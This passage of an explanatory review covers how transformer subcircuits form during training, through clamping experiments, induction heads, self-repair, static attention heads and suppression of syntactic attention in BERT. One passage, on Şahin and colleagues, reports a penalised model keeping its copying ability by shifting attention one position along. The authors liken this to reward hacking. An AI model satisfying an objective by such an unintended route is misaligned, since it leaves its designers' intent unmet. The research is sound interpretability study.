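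This objection affects estimates of how much each part contributes to the delay. As Singh and colleagues point out, it weakens the main inference less, because a phase change that still occurs on an easier version of the task is, if anything, stronger evidence that the remaining steps interact.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, a theoretical study, divides the induction head in a similar way. Three of the model's 19 parameters make up the head. One controls attention from each label to the image before it, another controls the matching of the query to the copied image, and the third controls the output of the retrieved label. In a masked run that trained only these three and held the other 16 at zero, the loss curve was almost the same as in ordinary training, though it fell slightly faster. The induction head in this model can therefore form without the other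 16 parameters.

When the inputs are all at right angles to each other and all three numbers start at zero, the paper proves that they always emerge in the same order: output, then matching, then previous-token attention. Learning can start from zero here, unlike in the pure product, because an untrained attention layer spreads its attention evenly and returns an average of everything in the context, including the correct label. This average is enough for the output weight to start growing, which gives matching a weak signal to learn from. Once both are in place, the first layer learns quickly.

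Uniform attention may also explain why supplying step 1 had so little effect in Singh and colleagues' experiments. In a sequence of five tokens, an untrained first-layer head already puts about half its attention on the previous token at the first label and about a quarter at the second.

Singh and colleagues regard copying as the part that earlier work overlooked, and present their three subcircuits as different from the set Reddy (2023) found with progress measures. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* interprets Reddy's model differently, mapping its three parameters exactly onto previous-token attention, matching and output. If that is right, clamping gave causal support to a division that earlier work had already proposed, at least in outline.

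### How good the supplied part has to be

Singh and colleagues also tested an imperfect version of the finished part by clamping one induction head to noisy attention patterns, this time leaving the other second-layer heads active. They measured a pattern's strength as the attention on the correct label minus the attention on the wrong one, so a pattern with attention of 0.7 and 0.3 has a strength of 0.4. As they lowered the strength from 1, the smooth exponential curve became a slower exponential one. At a strength of 0, the clamped head carried no information about the answer, and the usual phase change returned as the other heads learned the task.

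At a strength of −1, the head attended only to the wrong label, and the loss again fell smoothly. The network had learned to copy both labels from the sequence and then subtract the one the clamped head attended to. Singh and colleagues call this an anti-induction head. They sometimes saw such heads form naturally when there were only two possible labels. With more labels, imperfect versions worked less reliably across label pairs, which may be why ordinary training did not produce anti-induction heads there.

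So a smooth curve shows that the clamp supplied what was missing, but the network may have used it in an unintended way. For example, making the head attend to the wrong label might be meant to disrupt matching, but it would let the network find the right label by elimination.

### More classes slow matching, more labels slow copying

A division into subcircuits is more convincing if it predicts something new. Singh and colleagues varied the number of image classes and the number of labels. Increasing either number delayed the phase change in the ordinary network, but the reason cannot be identified from its loss curve alone.

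The clamped runs separate the effect of adding classes from the effect of adding labels. With the first layer and copying supplied, more classes made matching slower to learn, while more labels made no difference. With matching supplied, more labels made copying much slower to learn, but more classes did not. This makes sense, because telling 200 characters apart takes more precise queries and keys than telling 50 apart, and a larger set of labels takes a more precise mapping from values to outputs. When only the first layer was supplied, so that matching and copying developed together, both changes delayed learning.

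Most of this held across seeds, although in some ordinary runs the network learned 15 labels as quickly as 10. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but this is a long extrapolation from sequences with two labelled images.

Learning time also depends on context length. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, the output weight takes time proportional to the number of image-label pairs $N$ to learn, while matching and previous-token attention take time proportional to $N^2$. An untrained first layer mixes the previous token with all the others, so the signal for matching weakens quickly as the context grows. The same model could not have predicted the effect of extra labels, because it represents labels as random vectors with no preferred direction, and a single number is enough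 to copy them all.

### Finished weights from another seed

Singh and colleagues clamped activations rather than weights because a second layer learned much faster when paired with a fully trained first layer from the same seed than with one from a different seed.

The product model contains a simple version of the problem. The solutions $(1,1,1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$ both give the right output, so one training run may finish with $a=1$ and another with $a=-1$. Suppose a new run holds $a$ at one of these values and starts with $b=0.01$ and $c=0.005$. With $a=1$, $b$ and $c$ grow together and get close to 1 after about 4.9 time units. With $a=-1$, they need opposite signs, so $c$ has to shrink and pass through zero first, and learning takes about 6.0 units. If $b$ and $c$ start exactly equal in this case, they shrink to zero together and the network never learns.

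Both values of $a$ are perfect, but they differ in how they fit the untrained factors. Singh and colleagues draw the same parallel with their transformer, where the choice is among subspaces of a 64-dimensional residual stream rather than between two signs. A first layer from the same seed presumably learned to write to subspaces that the second layer's initial weights already read from.

Fixed weights do not always cause this trouble. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a model with one attention head and one MLP layer to add neighboring numbers in a list, modulo 17. When they fixed the embeddings and the query and key matrices at their final values from an ordinary run and trained the remaining layers from random weights, the plateau largely disappeared. The retrained layers come after the attention and only have to learn to use its output, which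 may be easier than learning new queries for keys in an unfamiliar subspace. Singh and colleagues' second layers could also use foreign first layers, but more slowly, so the main risk of fixing weights is misleading results about timing.

That risk affects another of Gopalani and Hu's results. When they fixed the MLP at its final values and retrained everything else, the plateau remained, and they conclude that a finished MLP helps little compared with finished attention. But the fixed MLP was trained on input in a particular form, which the untrained attention layer has to learn to produce. The result could mean that the MLP was never the bottleneck, or that a finished MLP works badly with a new attention layer.

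The other intervention avoids this problem because it acts on attention directly. From a chosen step onward, it multiplies the attention at the correct positions by a constant. A factor of 10 made the model learn sooner, and factors of 0.5 and 0.2 made it learn much later.

### Why progress measures still showed a phase change

Perfecting the matching at each checkpoint of an ordinary run gave a sudden drop, whereas clamping it throughout training gave a smooth curve.

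The product model shows where the difference comes from. Setting $b$ and $c$ to 1 at each checkpoint of the ordinary run gives a loss of $\tfrac12(1-a)^2$, which tracks $a$. This loss is 0.48 at $t=50$, when $a$ is 0.02. It is still about 0.41 at $t=90$, then falls to about 0.13 by $t=98$. This is a phase change, even though $a$ is a single number with no interacting parts. When $b$ and $c$ are clamped to 1 from the beginning, $a$ reaches 0.9 after 2.3 time units, compared with 99.5 in the ordinary run.

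The measure accurately tracks how far $a$ has developed, but $b$ and $c$ determine how fast it develops. The sudden drop therefore doesn't show that $a$ inherently forms suddenly.

Singh and colleagues' progress measures still correctly showed that copying develops sooner than the combination of steps 2 to 5. But both curves dropped suddenly, so the measures did not show that copying, unlike the combination, is a single smooth part.

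Other progress measures can be smooth even when the loss is not. Gopalani and Hu tracked the share of attention on the correct positions, which rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8. Much of the rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely moving. The shape of a progress curve depends on the quantity measured, which is another reason not to infer subcircuits from that shape.

### Supplying attention in larger models

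Singh and colleagues call the small scale of their experiments a limitation, and it is a serious one. Their network has two layers and no MLPs, its sequences have five tokens, and the clamping runs use a single induction head. A language model has many more components that could interact, and it trains on many tasks at once, so its loss curve may be harder to separate into the effects of individual components.

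The closest experiment at a larger scale concerns factual recall. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people. Each biography gives six facts about a person, such as birthplace and employer, and the wording and order vary. The training data contains many biographies of the same person, and the model has to store the facts in its weights.

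The model first learns how common each birthplace or employer is overall. Its loss then plateaus at the lowest level possible without information about individuals, and the length of the plateau grows almost in proportion to the number of people. The model learns who was born where only after the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that it spends the plateau learning where to attend. To recall a fact, it has to carry information from the person's name to the position where it predicts, say, a city. If it doesn't attend to the name from that position, the error in predicting the city doesn't flow back to the name's position, where the MLP layers would store the fact.

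They tested this by replacing attention patterns during training. They trained a reference model and saved checkpoints, then trained a new model from the same initial weights. At every step, they ran a chosen checkpoint on the same text as the new model and used the checkpoint's attention patterns in place of the new model's own. No gradient passed through the copied patterns, so the new model learned everything except where to attend.

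With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from later in the plateau worked better than earlier ones. This supports the idea that the developing attention was delaying the rest of the model. Like Singh and colleagues' matching clamp, the experiment gives causal evidence, here in a network with MLP layers and 64 heads.

Patterns from very early in training, at steps 500 and 1,000, were significantly worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage the reference model was learning how common each answer is, so it attended more to the words that indicate the type of fact and less to names. An untrained model attends almost evenly, so names get about as much attention as other words. Clamping to patterns from a partly trained checkpoint may therefore hold learning back more than clamping to those of an untrained model.

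The experiment is less specific than Singh and colleagues' clamps, because it supplies the attention patterns of every head in every layer. It shows that some attention-based circuit forms during the plateau, but Zucchet and colleagues had to examine the patterns to argue which one. They found that attention from the predicted fact to the name rises throughout the plateau, and they describe this analysis as purely correlational. They also ran the replacement experiment with a single seed, and both models began with the same weights. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether patterns from a different seed would work as well, though the subspace problem is less severe for attention patterns.

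Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, got a similar result on a task where the correct attention is known exactly. The model sees 16 random bits and must predict 16 more, each of which depends on whether three particular earlier bits contain an odd or even number of ones. In ordinary training, the loss stays flat for long stretches and drops suddenly when the model finds the right three positions for one of the outputs. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

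They also studied the Pythia language models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, but only after training. They took the first checkpoint that could do a given task, such as continuing a repeated sequence, and copied the attention patterns of up to 16 of its heads into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the ability, so the rest of the computation must have been largely in place by the earlier checkpoint. But the two checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart, so the experiment does not show how long the missing attention patterns had been limiting the model, or how its other parts would have developed if those patterns had been present from the start.

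Doing that in a language model would require a pattern to impose, and Baherwani and colleagues point out that natural text has no single correct pattern. A researcher could take patterns from a trained model, as Zucchet and colleagues did, but she would then supply many circuits at once unless she already knew which heads to choose.

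## Redundancy and compensation: when the network replaces what was masked

If an ability survives a masked run, it may never have depended on the masked circuit, or another part of the network may have performed the circuit's function instead.

Redundancy means that several components of an ordinary network already do the same job. Compensation means that other components take over the job of a masked one, either within a single forward pass or during training. In a finished network the weights are fixed, but later layers can still compensate within a forward pass because their input has changed. Researchers call this self-repair. If training continues after a component is removed, other components can also relearn its function, as happened with pruned concepts in the models studied by Lo and others. If a component is masked from the start of training, the others may learn the function it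 would otherwise have had.

The ablation rise $R$ reflects redundancy and self-repair, because neither requires a change in the weights. The compensation that other components can learn affects only the training gap $G$.

### Spare heads that speed up learning

All eight second-layer heads in Singh and colleagues' full network behave like induction heads to some degree. The strongest, Head 3, also emerges first. Removing Head 3 after training lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. But when Singh and colleagues kept only Head 3, accuracy was still 98%. Head 3 can nearly do the task alone, as can the other seven together, so removing one head at a time doesn't show how much Head 3 can do.

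Singh and colleagues conclude that the heads' contributions add up. Accuracy depends only on which label has the highest logit. If several heads all raise the correct label's logit, the answer can stay correct when one of them is removed, although the network assigns it a lower probability. They warn that removing components one at a time can lead researchers to dismiss heads that do perform the function.

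The first layer has the same problem. Only one of its three previous-token heads seemed to have a strong effect when removed alone. But when any one of the three was the only active head in its layer, at least one of the strongest induction heads scored above the 50% expected from guessing. In these tests the second layer kept its original value vectors, so the first layer affected only where the induction heads attended. The best pair, one previous-token head and Head 3, reached 90%.

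These results don't show whether the network needed several induction heads to *learn* the task. To test this, Singh and colleagues repeated the single-head training described earlier for each of the eight heads, starting from the same initial weights. Every network reached near-perfect accuracy, but later than the full network, so the extra heads sped up learning but weren't needed for the final accuracy.

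The additive example from earlier shows how both can be true. Suppose $n$ identical parts add up to the output, the target is 1, and every part starts at 0. Each part follows

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = 1-\sum_j u_j$$

so the sum is $1-e^{-nt}$. With eight parts, the error shrinks eight times as fast as with one. At the end each part equals 1/8, and removing one raises the loss to only $\tfrac12(1/8)^2 \approx 0.008$, compared with 0.5 before training. Every part looks dispensable, but a network with only one of them takes eight times as long to learn. The delay in the real network was much milder than that.

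The example also suggests why a head can be weak in the full network but fully capable when trained alone. Each part stops growing once the total error is gone, even if it could have learned more of the job. Singh and colleagues similarly suggest that the heads race to reduce the loss. Head 3 learned fastest on its own, which may be why it became the strongest head in the full network. But speed alone doesn't explain everything, since Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network and the third slowest when trained alone. Singh and colleagues suspect that Head 3's presence helped Head 1 learn, so a head's speed when trained alone may be a poor predictor of its speed in the full network.

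A masked run may need to train for longer than the full network. If Singh and colleagues had stopped their single-head runs when the full network finished learning, some of those heads would have looked incapable of the task. The experiment is small, with one set of initial weights, one short task, and a second layer in which every head could do the same job.

### Self-repair in finished networks

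McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a fully trained language model with 7 billion parameters. They measured each layer's importance in two ways on factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. The first measure, the direct effect, is how much the layer's output by itself raises the logit of the model's top answer. They calculated it by multiplying that output by the model's final matrix. The second is how far the same logit falls when resample ablation is applied to the layer and the change passes through all later layers.

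For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the direct effect suggests, even though it also removes information that later layers might use. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention in layer 18, and the attention in layer 20 then contributed more to the same answer than it had in the intact model. The other attention layers hardly changed, but several MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less.

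Only the attention layer took over some of the ablated layer's function. The MLP layers had been pushing the logit down, and after the ablation they pushed it down less. This limited the logit's fall but replaced nothing that the ablated layer computed. The compensation was only partial, and McGrath and colleagues describe their individual examples as largely anecdotal. They were surprised to find compensation in a model trained without dropout, because nothing in its training had rewarded coping with missing parts.

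A newer result suggests that part of this may be ordinary behavior that ablation reveals. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighboring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, while layers further apart were mostly unrelated or positively related. So in an intact network, a layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, on nearly every token.

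The network learns this correction fairly slowly. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, there was no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through training, but it was visible in the middle layers by 21%, and it strengthened and spread for the rest of the run. Patrawala and colleagues also report that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution.

If a later layer partly cancels what an earlier one writes, that alone would make ablating the earlier layer look less harmful than its direct effect suggests. Suppose one layer writes a vector $c$ and the next adds $-kc$ to its other output, leaving $(1-k)c$. The first layer's direct effect is the effect of $c$, but ablating that layer also removes the correction, so the final output loses only $(1-k)c$. A fraction $k$ of the damage seems to have been repaired, although no component has taken over the ablated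 layer's function.

This cannot fully explain the Hydra effect. The correction comes mainly from the next layer, but the response in McGrath and colleagues' example came two layers later. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the correction in GPT-2 or the Phi models, and suspect that dropout is the reason. They treat self-repair as a related but separate phenomenon that appears only under ablation.

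Whatever its cause, self-repair develops while the component is working, as other layers learn to correct it or fill in for it. A network that never had the component would have no such response to learn, so a small $R$ due to self-repair is weak evidence that $G$ would be small too.

### Failed attempts to suppress induction

Şahin and colleagues encountered compensation when they tried to train language models that could not copy. Before settling on loss masking, they tried two interventions that acted more directly on the induction circuit, and both failed.

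The first was a penalty on the attention pattern that defines induction heads. They added the average prefix-matching score over all $n$ heads to the loss:

$$L_{\text{penalty}} = \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{h=1}^{n} \text{PrefixMatching}(h)$$

In one version, they computed the score on repeated random sequences, which they fed to the model separately from its training text. The model learned to avoid the pattern on those sequences but kept using it on natural language, where it also continued to copy. In the other version, they computed the score on the training text, at the positions where a repeated pair made copying possible. The score fell on both kinds of text, but the model still learned to repeat random sequences at both penalty strengths they report.

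Suppose a text contains A B C and later A again. At the second A, an ordinary induction head attends to B, which the penalty discouraged. The attention patterns showed that the penalised model instead attended to C, one position further along, where the penalty did not apply. It still retrieved B, presumably because earlier heads had moved the necessary information to C's position. A previous-token head already copies B's identity there, and another head could add that A came two tokens back.

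In the second intervention, Şahin and colleagues reset induction heads as they formed. They trained a model with 160 million parameters and gave new random weights to every head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. Training continued normally, but the model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as in an ordinary run. When they also reset the optimizer state for those heads (the running averages of past gradients that determine the size of each update), training got stuck and prefix-matching scores rose in every head.

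The tripled count of induction heads includes every head scoring above 0.25, but the procedure did not reset heads scoring between 0.25 and 0.3. It did not achieve its purpose in any case, but it may have favored many weak induction heads over a few strong ones, which would raise the count without a matching rise in copying.

Both interventions mask a structure, either an attention pattern or a set of heads, but not the function of copying. Tokens that complete a repeated pair make up almost a third of the data. As long as they count toward the loss, copying them gives a network a large advantage, and the network will tend to learn some way to do it. Şahin and colleagues compare the outcome to reward hacking, in which a system satisfies its objective in a way its designers did not intend. They turned to masking the loss for this reason.

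Clamping a head's output to zero also masks a structure, and unlike a penalty it does so completely, but the function can survive if other components can learn it. Which kind of masking is appropriate depends on the question. Şahin and colleagues wanted to know what a model learns without copying, and the penalty was useless for that. However, the same run shows fairly clearly that copying does not require the standard induction pattern.

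The penalised run also shows why researchers should test a masked function by the network's behavior. The prefix-matching score fell as intended, and anyone who looked only at that score would have concluded that the intervention worked. Having the model repeat random tokens revealed the failure. Prefix matching is a reasonable sign of copying in an ordinary run, but when training directly penalises the score, it can fall even though the model still copies.

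### Heads with static attention patterns

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on compensation as part of research on making training more efficient. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, they fixed where some heads attend and then continued training. Their main model has 124 million parameters and 144 heads in 12 layers, and it trains on 2.46 billion tokens of web text in 5,000 updates.

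Halfway through, they recorded every head's attention patterns on 32 sequences and ranked the heads by how much those patterns varied between texts. They then gave each of the 25% of heads that varied least a static pattern close to its own average.

This clamps the head's attention pattern to a constant from the middle of training onward. The head loses its queries and keys, but it still moves information that depends on the text.

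Li and colleagues measured the effect of replacing heads on perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, so a 1% rise in perplexity corresponds to a rise of about 0.01 nats in loss. Across three random seeds, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity after training from 23.86 to 24.05, or 0.77%, and replacing half raised it by 2.5%. In a model with a billion parameters, replacing a quarter raised it from 12.45 to 12.51, or 0.5%, though this comes from a single pretraining run. With a quarter of the heads replaced, the updates after the replacement were 5 to 7% faster.

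Most of the recovery depended on further training, as a comparison of different replacement times in the smaller model shows. Each row is a single run with a quarter of the heads replaced:

| Training completed before replacement | Updates remaining | Final rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3,750 | 0.72% |
| 40% | 3,000 | 0.72% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 0.66% |
| 60% | 2,000 | 0.71% |
| 75% | 1,250 | 0.94% |
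| 100% | 0 | 8.17% |

The last row is a post-hoc ablation, and it suggests more than ten times as much harm as replacement at the midpoint. None of the rows gives $G$, because the heads worked normally for a quarter of training before even the earliest replacement.

Replacement at 25% of training initially raised perplexity by 2.7%, which is an increase in loss of about 0.027 nats. The gap in training loss was only 0.006 nats after 200 updates, and it was the same at the end of training, more than 3,500 updates later. These figures come from different text, so the comparison is rough, but the network seems to have compensated for about three quarters of the damage within those 200 updates and for little or nothing more after that.

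Later replacements hurt more at first, with an immediate rise of 8.0% at the end of training, and the network recovered from them more slowly. Li and colleagues point out that a late replacement leaves less time to adapt. The learning rate probably matters too, because it falls steadily over the run. Under their schedule, it is between three and four times smaller at 75% of training than at 25%, so the same number of updates can change the network much less.

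### Random patterns and removed heads

Li and colleagues also tried static patterns with random preferences for certain positions and distances. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by just under 0.8%, compared with 0.66% for the average patterns in the same set of runs. The heads may therefore work nearly as well with a random pattern. Li and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Dong and others, in which models do useful computation with random token mixing that doesn't depend on the input.

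Their other controls make a different explanation more likely: the small rise in perplexity at 25% probably had more to do with how well the rest of the network coped than with how useful random attention is. With half of the heads replaced, random patterns raised perplexity by just over 3.2%, about 0.6 percentage points more than average patterns did. In a separate set of runs, removing the same kind of low-variation heads raised it by 3.0%, about 0.5 points more than average patterns. Giving heads random patterns was therefore roughly as harmful as removing them.

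The choice of heads mattered more. When Li and colleagues gave average patterns to randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer, perplexity rose by 3.6% at the 50% setting, more than when the low-variation heads were removed completely. Their procedure would presumably skip induction heads, whose attention changes with every text, so the results do not show how well a network copes when these heads lose their patterns.

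The static patterns also had an effect that did not show up in perplexity. Li and colleagues trained several of the finished models to look up values paired with keys, using sequences with eight pairs, and then tested them on sequences of the same length with 64 pairs. The model with static heads got 54% right, compared with 26 to 29% for the ordinary model and two models with heads removed. Imposing static patterns on an ordinary model that had already learned the task did not consistently help, so the advantage seems to come from how the network developed with the patterns in place. However, the models with removed heads did better when the test sequences were longer but had no additional pairs.

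### Why the cost of one head did not predict the final cost

One way to choose heads for replacement is to test them one at a time and pick those whose replacement raises the loss least. Li and colleagues replaced each head individually at the midpoint, measured the immediate rise in loss, and checked which simple scores predicted it. The best predictor was how much the replacement changed the direction of the residual stream after that head's layer, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The score they use to choose heads, variation between texts, had a rank correlation of 0.72.

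They next used each score to choose 36 heads, replaced the whole set at once from the same checkpoint, and trained for another 2,500 updates:

| Score used to choose the heads | Average cost of one head | Immediate cost of all 36 | Cost after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in residual direction | 0.033% | 4.14% | 0.79% |
| Variation between texts | 0.058% | 5.09% | 0.67% |

Masking one set of heads did less immediate harm than masking the other but more harm in the end, even though the two sets shared 23 heads. Li and colleagues suggest that interactions among the heads, adaptation during the remaining training, or both could be responsible.

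If the heads acted independently, the immediate damage from replacing 36 of them would be roughly 1.2% in the first set and 2.1% in the second. The actual damage was about 3.5 and 2.4 times as high. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because replacing one head does little damage when others can compensate for it, but replacing several together does more. Singh and colleagues saw the same thing with their induction heads. This interaction does not explain the reversal, however, because replacing the first set still did less damage immediately after all 36 replacements. The order changed only during the training that followed, so the two sets must have differed in how well the network could adapt to losing them.

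Li and colleagues do not identify what made one set easier to adapt to. One possibility is that a head with nearly the same pattern on every text loses little once its value and output matrices adapt, while a head whose output is small at the midpoint may have been about to become important. The comparison rests on one training run per set. Resampling the test text gave a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.15% for the final difference, but this does not cover variation between runs.

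## Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT: is it needed for grammar?

The heads that Li and colleagues replaced attend to much the same positions in every text. A head that follows grammar has to attend to different positions in different sentences, because a verb's subject may be one word back or ten. BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words, develops several heads that follow grammar. Chen and colleagues trained versions of BERT with a penalty that discouraged this kind of attention, to find out whether the model needs it to learn grammar.

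### Measuring attention and grammar

A dependency parse links each word in a sentence to the word it modifies, called its parent. In "builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests" is "builds". Syntactic attention structure is the tendency of individual attention heads to specialise in particular kinds of link. For example, one head may attend to adjectives that modify a noun, and another to the objects of verbs.

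Chen and colleagues measured this structure by reading a parse directly off the attention weights. For a word $i$, they took a head's guess at the parent to be the word with the strongest attention to or from $i$:

$$f_h(i) = \arg\max_j \, \max(\alpha_{ij}, \alpha_{ji})$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the head's attention from word $i$ to word $j$. For each kind of link, they picked the most accurate head. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words whose parent these chosen heads identify. They computed it on 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*. The measure is generous because choosing the right head for a word requires knowing what kind of link the word has. It also measures only where heads attend, not whether the model uses that information.

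They tested grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. According to *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), the sets cover 13 phenomena in English. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other is not, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". BERT does not assign a probability to a whole sentence, so Chen and colleagues hid one token at a time and added up the log-probabilities it gave to the hidden tokens:

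$$\text{PLL}(x) = \sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

The model gets a pair right if the acceptable sentence scores higher, so guessing gives 50%.

### Syntactic attention appears before grammar

The ordinary runs used the 12-layer BERT-base with three random seeds. Training became numerically unstable in some runs, so the analysis stops at 300,000 steps. In every run, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. UAS jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began rising sharply a little later, while the loss was still falling.

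Chen and colleagues call these two moments the structure onset and the capabilities onset. They placed each at the point where the curve $f$ bends upward most sharply:

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t \big\{[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)] - [f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]\big\}$$

Both jumps also appear in continuous measures, such as the attention weight on the correct word, so they are not artefacts of scoring each answer as right or wrong.

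This order suggests that grammatical ability builds on syntactic attention, but a shared cause could produce the same order. A comparison of finished models does not support the idea. Across 25 published BERT models that differ only in random seed, Chen and colleagues found no relation between UAS and either BLiMP accuracy or loss. They report $R^2$ values of −317 and −2,821, but an ordinary regression line cannot have a negative $R^2$ on the data it was fitted to, so the scatter plots are better evidence than these numbers. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* similarly reports that how well a probe could recover parses from a model did not explain the model's BLiMP accuracy.

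The lack of correlation is fairly weak evidence against a causal role, because all 25 models presumably have a good deal of syntactic attention. If grammar requires only a minimum amount, differences above that minimum would not matter. When Chen and colleagues promoted syntactic attention in one of the training experiments described below, BLiMP accuracy began to rise before UAS had finished rising, which hints at such a threshold.

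The timing of the jump may also depend on how much text the model has seen, which in ordinary training grows with the number of steps. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated the two by training a smaller BERT on fixed datasets of different sizes and evaluating each model at its best checkpoint. UAS still rose sharply over a narrow range of dataset sizes, so the jump does not depend only on how long the model has trained. In their simplified mathematical model of attention, heads specialise at exact thresholds in the amount of data, and weaker features need more data than stronger ones. These results do not show whether grammar depends on the heads, because testing that requires an intervention.

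### Suppression and promotion throughout training

The penalty described earlier adds $\lambda$ times the attention $\gamma$ between each word and its grammatical dependents to the loss, so a positive $\lambda$ suppresses this attention and a negative one promotes it. For a word $i$ and its dependent $j$,

$$\gamma(x_i,x_j) = \max_h \alpha^{(h)}_{ij} + \max_h \alpha^{(h)}_{ji}$$

where each maximum runs over every head in every layer. The maxima direct the pressure at whichever head attends most strongly to a given neighbor. If another head takes over, the penalty shifts to that head.

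Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention throughout training in one set of runs, promoted it throughout in another, and suppressed it for only the first 3,000 steps in a third. The table gives averages over three seeds, with standard errors for BLiMP. After 100,000 steps, a model had processed about 13 billion tokens.

| Run | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
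|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% ± 2 | 1.55 | 75% ± 5 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% ± 3 | 1.76 | 62% ± 5 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% ± 1 | 2.17 | 77% ± 1 |
| Suppressed until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 75% ± 1 | 1.55 | 76% ± 2 |

The runs with permanent suppression showed no clear structure onset or capabilities onset. Their BLiMP accuracy was 7 points lower than in the ordinary runs at 100,000 steps and 13 points lower at 300,000. With only three seeds, both gaps are slightly less than twice their combined standard error, so their exact size is uncertain.

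The suppressed models were also worse at predicting hidden words, so they may simply have been worse models overall. The table allows a rough check. At 300,000 steps, the suppressed models had about the same loss as the ordinary models at 100,000 steps (1.76 and 1.77), but their BLiMP accuracy was 12 points lower. The promoted models had by far the highest loss but still matched the ordinary models on BLiMP. Grammatical ability therefore seems to track syntactic attention more closely than it tracks overall model quality.

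Results on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, support the same conclusion. Researchers train a model further on each GLUE task before testing it. At 100,000 steps, the suppressed models scored 0.69 and the ordinary models 0.74. By 300,000 steps, the suppressed models had nearly caught up, with 0.73 against 0.74, although their BLiMP accuracy had not. The promoted models did much worse on GLUE, scoring 0.59 and later 0.63. Promotion had lowered the loss early in training, but forcing attention onto grammatical neighbors evidently left the models with less capacity for other things.

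Suppression reduced grammatical ability but did not eliminate it. At 100,000 steps, the ordinary models were 24 points above chance and the suppressed models 17. At 300,000 steps, the figures were 25 and 12. Some of the remaining ability may come from pairs that a model can solve by knowing which words commonly occur together. Chen and colleagues say that the model eventually learns other ways to represent some of the affected abilities.

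### An alternative strategy at 6,000 steps

The suppressed models' loss fell sharply at about 6,000 steps, well before the ordinary models' loss did, and was briefly lower than that of either the ordinary or the promoted models. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an alternative strategy that normally competes with syntactic attention.

To identify the strategy, Chen and colleagues cut segments of various lengths from 1,000 documents, hid one token in each, and measured the probability the model gave that token. The suppressed models improved first on the longest segments and then on progressively shorter ones. The ordinary models seemed to improve on all lengths at once, around the structure onset, but their saved checkpoints were too far apart to confirm this. Attention in the suppressed models also depended less on distance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the suppressed models relied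 on the content of the wider passage, much as a model that ignored word order would.

Competition is a reasonable explanation, but a simpler one also fits. Many grammatical neighbors are close together in the sentence, so the penalty pushes attention away from nearby words, and the model has to get more of its information from further away. That would explain why it learned to use long contexts sooner, even if syntactic attention doesn't prevent an ordinary model from doing the same.

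### Lifting the penalty partway through

If the alternative strategy is useful, a model might benefit from learning it first and syntactic attention afterwards. Chen and colleagues tested this by suppressing syntactic attention with $\lambda = 0.001$, then setting $\lambda$ to 0 after a chosen number of steps.

Ending the suppression at step 3,000 worked best. UAS then jumped earlier and higher than in the ordinary runs, and the loss at 100,000 steps was 1.75 instead of 1.77. This small gain is probably somewhat overstated, because they chose step 3,000 by comparing those same test losses at 100,000 steps. By 300,000 steps the two losses were equal, and the remaining differences on BLiMP and GLUE were not significant. But the predictions of an early-suppressed model still differed more from those of an ordinary model than two ordinary models' predictions differed from each other.

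Longer suppression made the jump in UAS later and smaller, until no clear jump occurred. The worst time to lift the penalty was around 6,000 steps, when the alternative strategy was starting to develop. Models released then did worse on loss, GLUE and BLiMP than models released earlier or later, even though later release prevented the jump in syntactic attention. The pattern was the same when Chen and colleagues tested every model exactly 50,000 steps after release, so shorter recovery time does not explain it.

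The results suggest that changing the objective in the middle of a phase change can do lasting damage. The learning rate may also have contributed. It rises over the first 10,000 steps, so a model released at step 6,000 adapts to the new objective with a learning rate about twice as high as one released at step 3,000. Repeating the experiment with a different warm-up would show whether the harmful time to change the objective depends on the alternative strategy or on the learning rate.

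These results bear on whether syntactic attention has a critical period, a stretch of training during which a network must learn something or struggle to learn it later. Achille and colleagues (2018) found such periods in networks that received degraded data early on. Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether their model has one. In their introduction, they propose that the alternative strategy ends a critical period. In one appendix, they say the term does not apply, since the model acquires syntactic attention as soon as the penalty stops. In another, they say the critical period they observed does not hold up in longer training.

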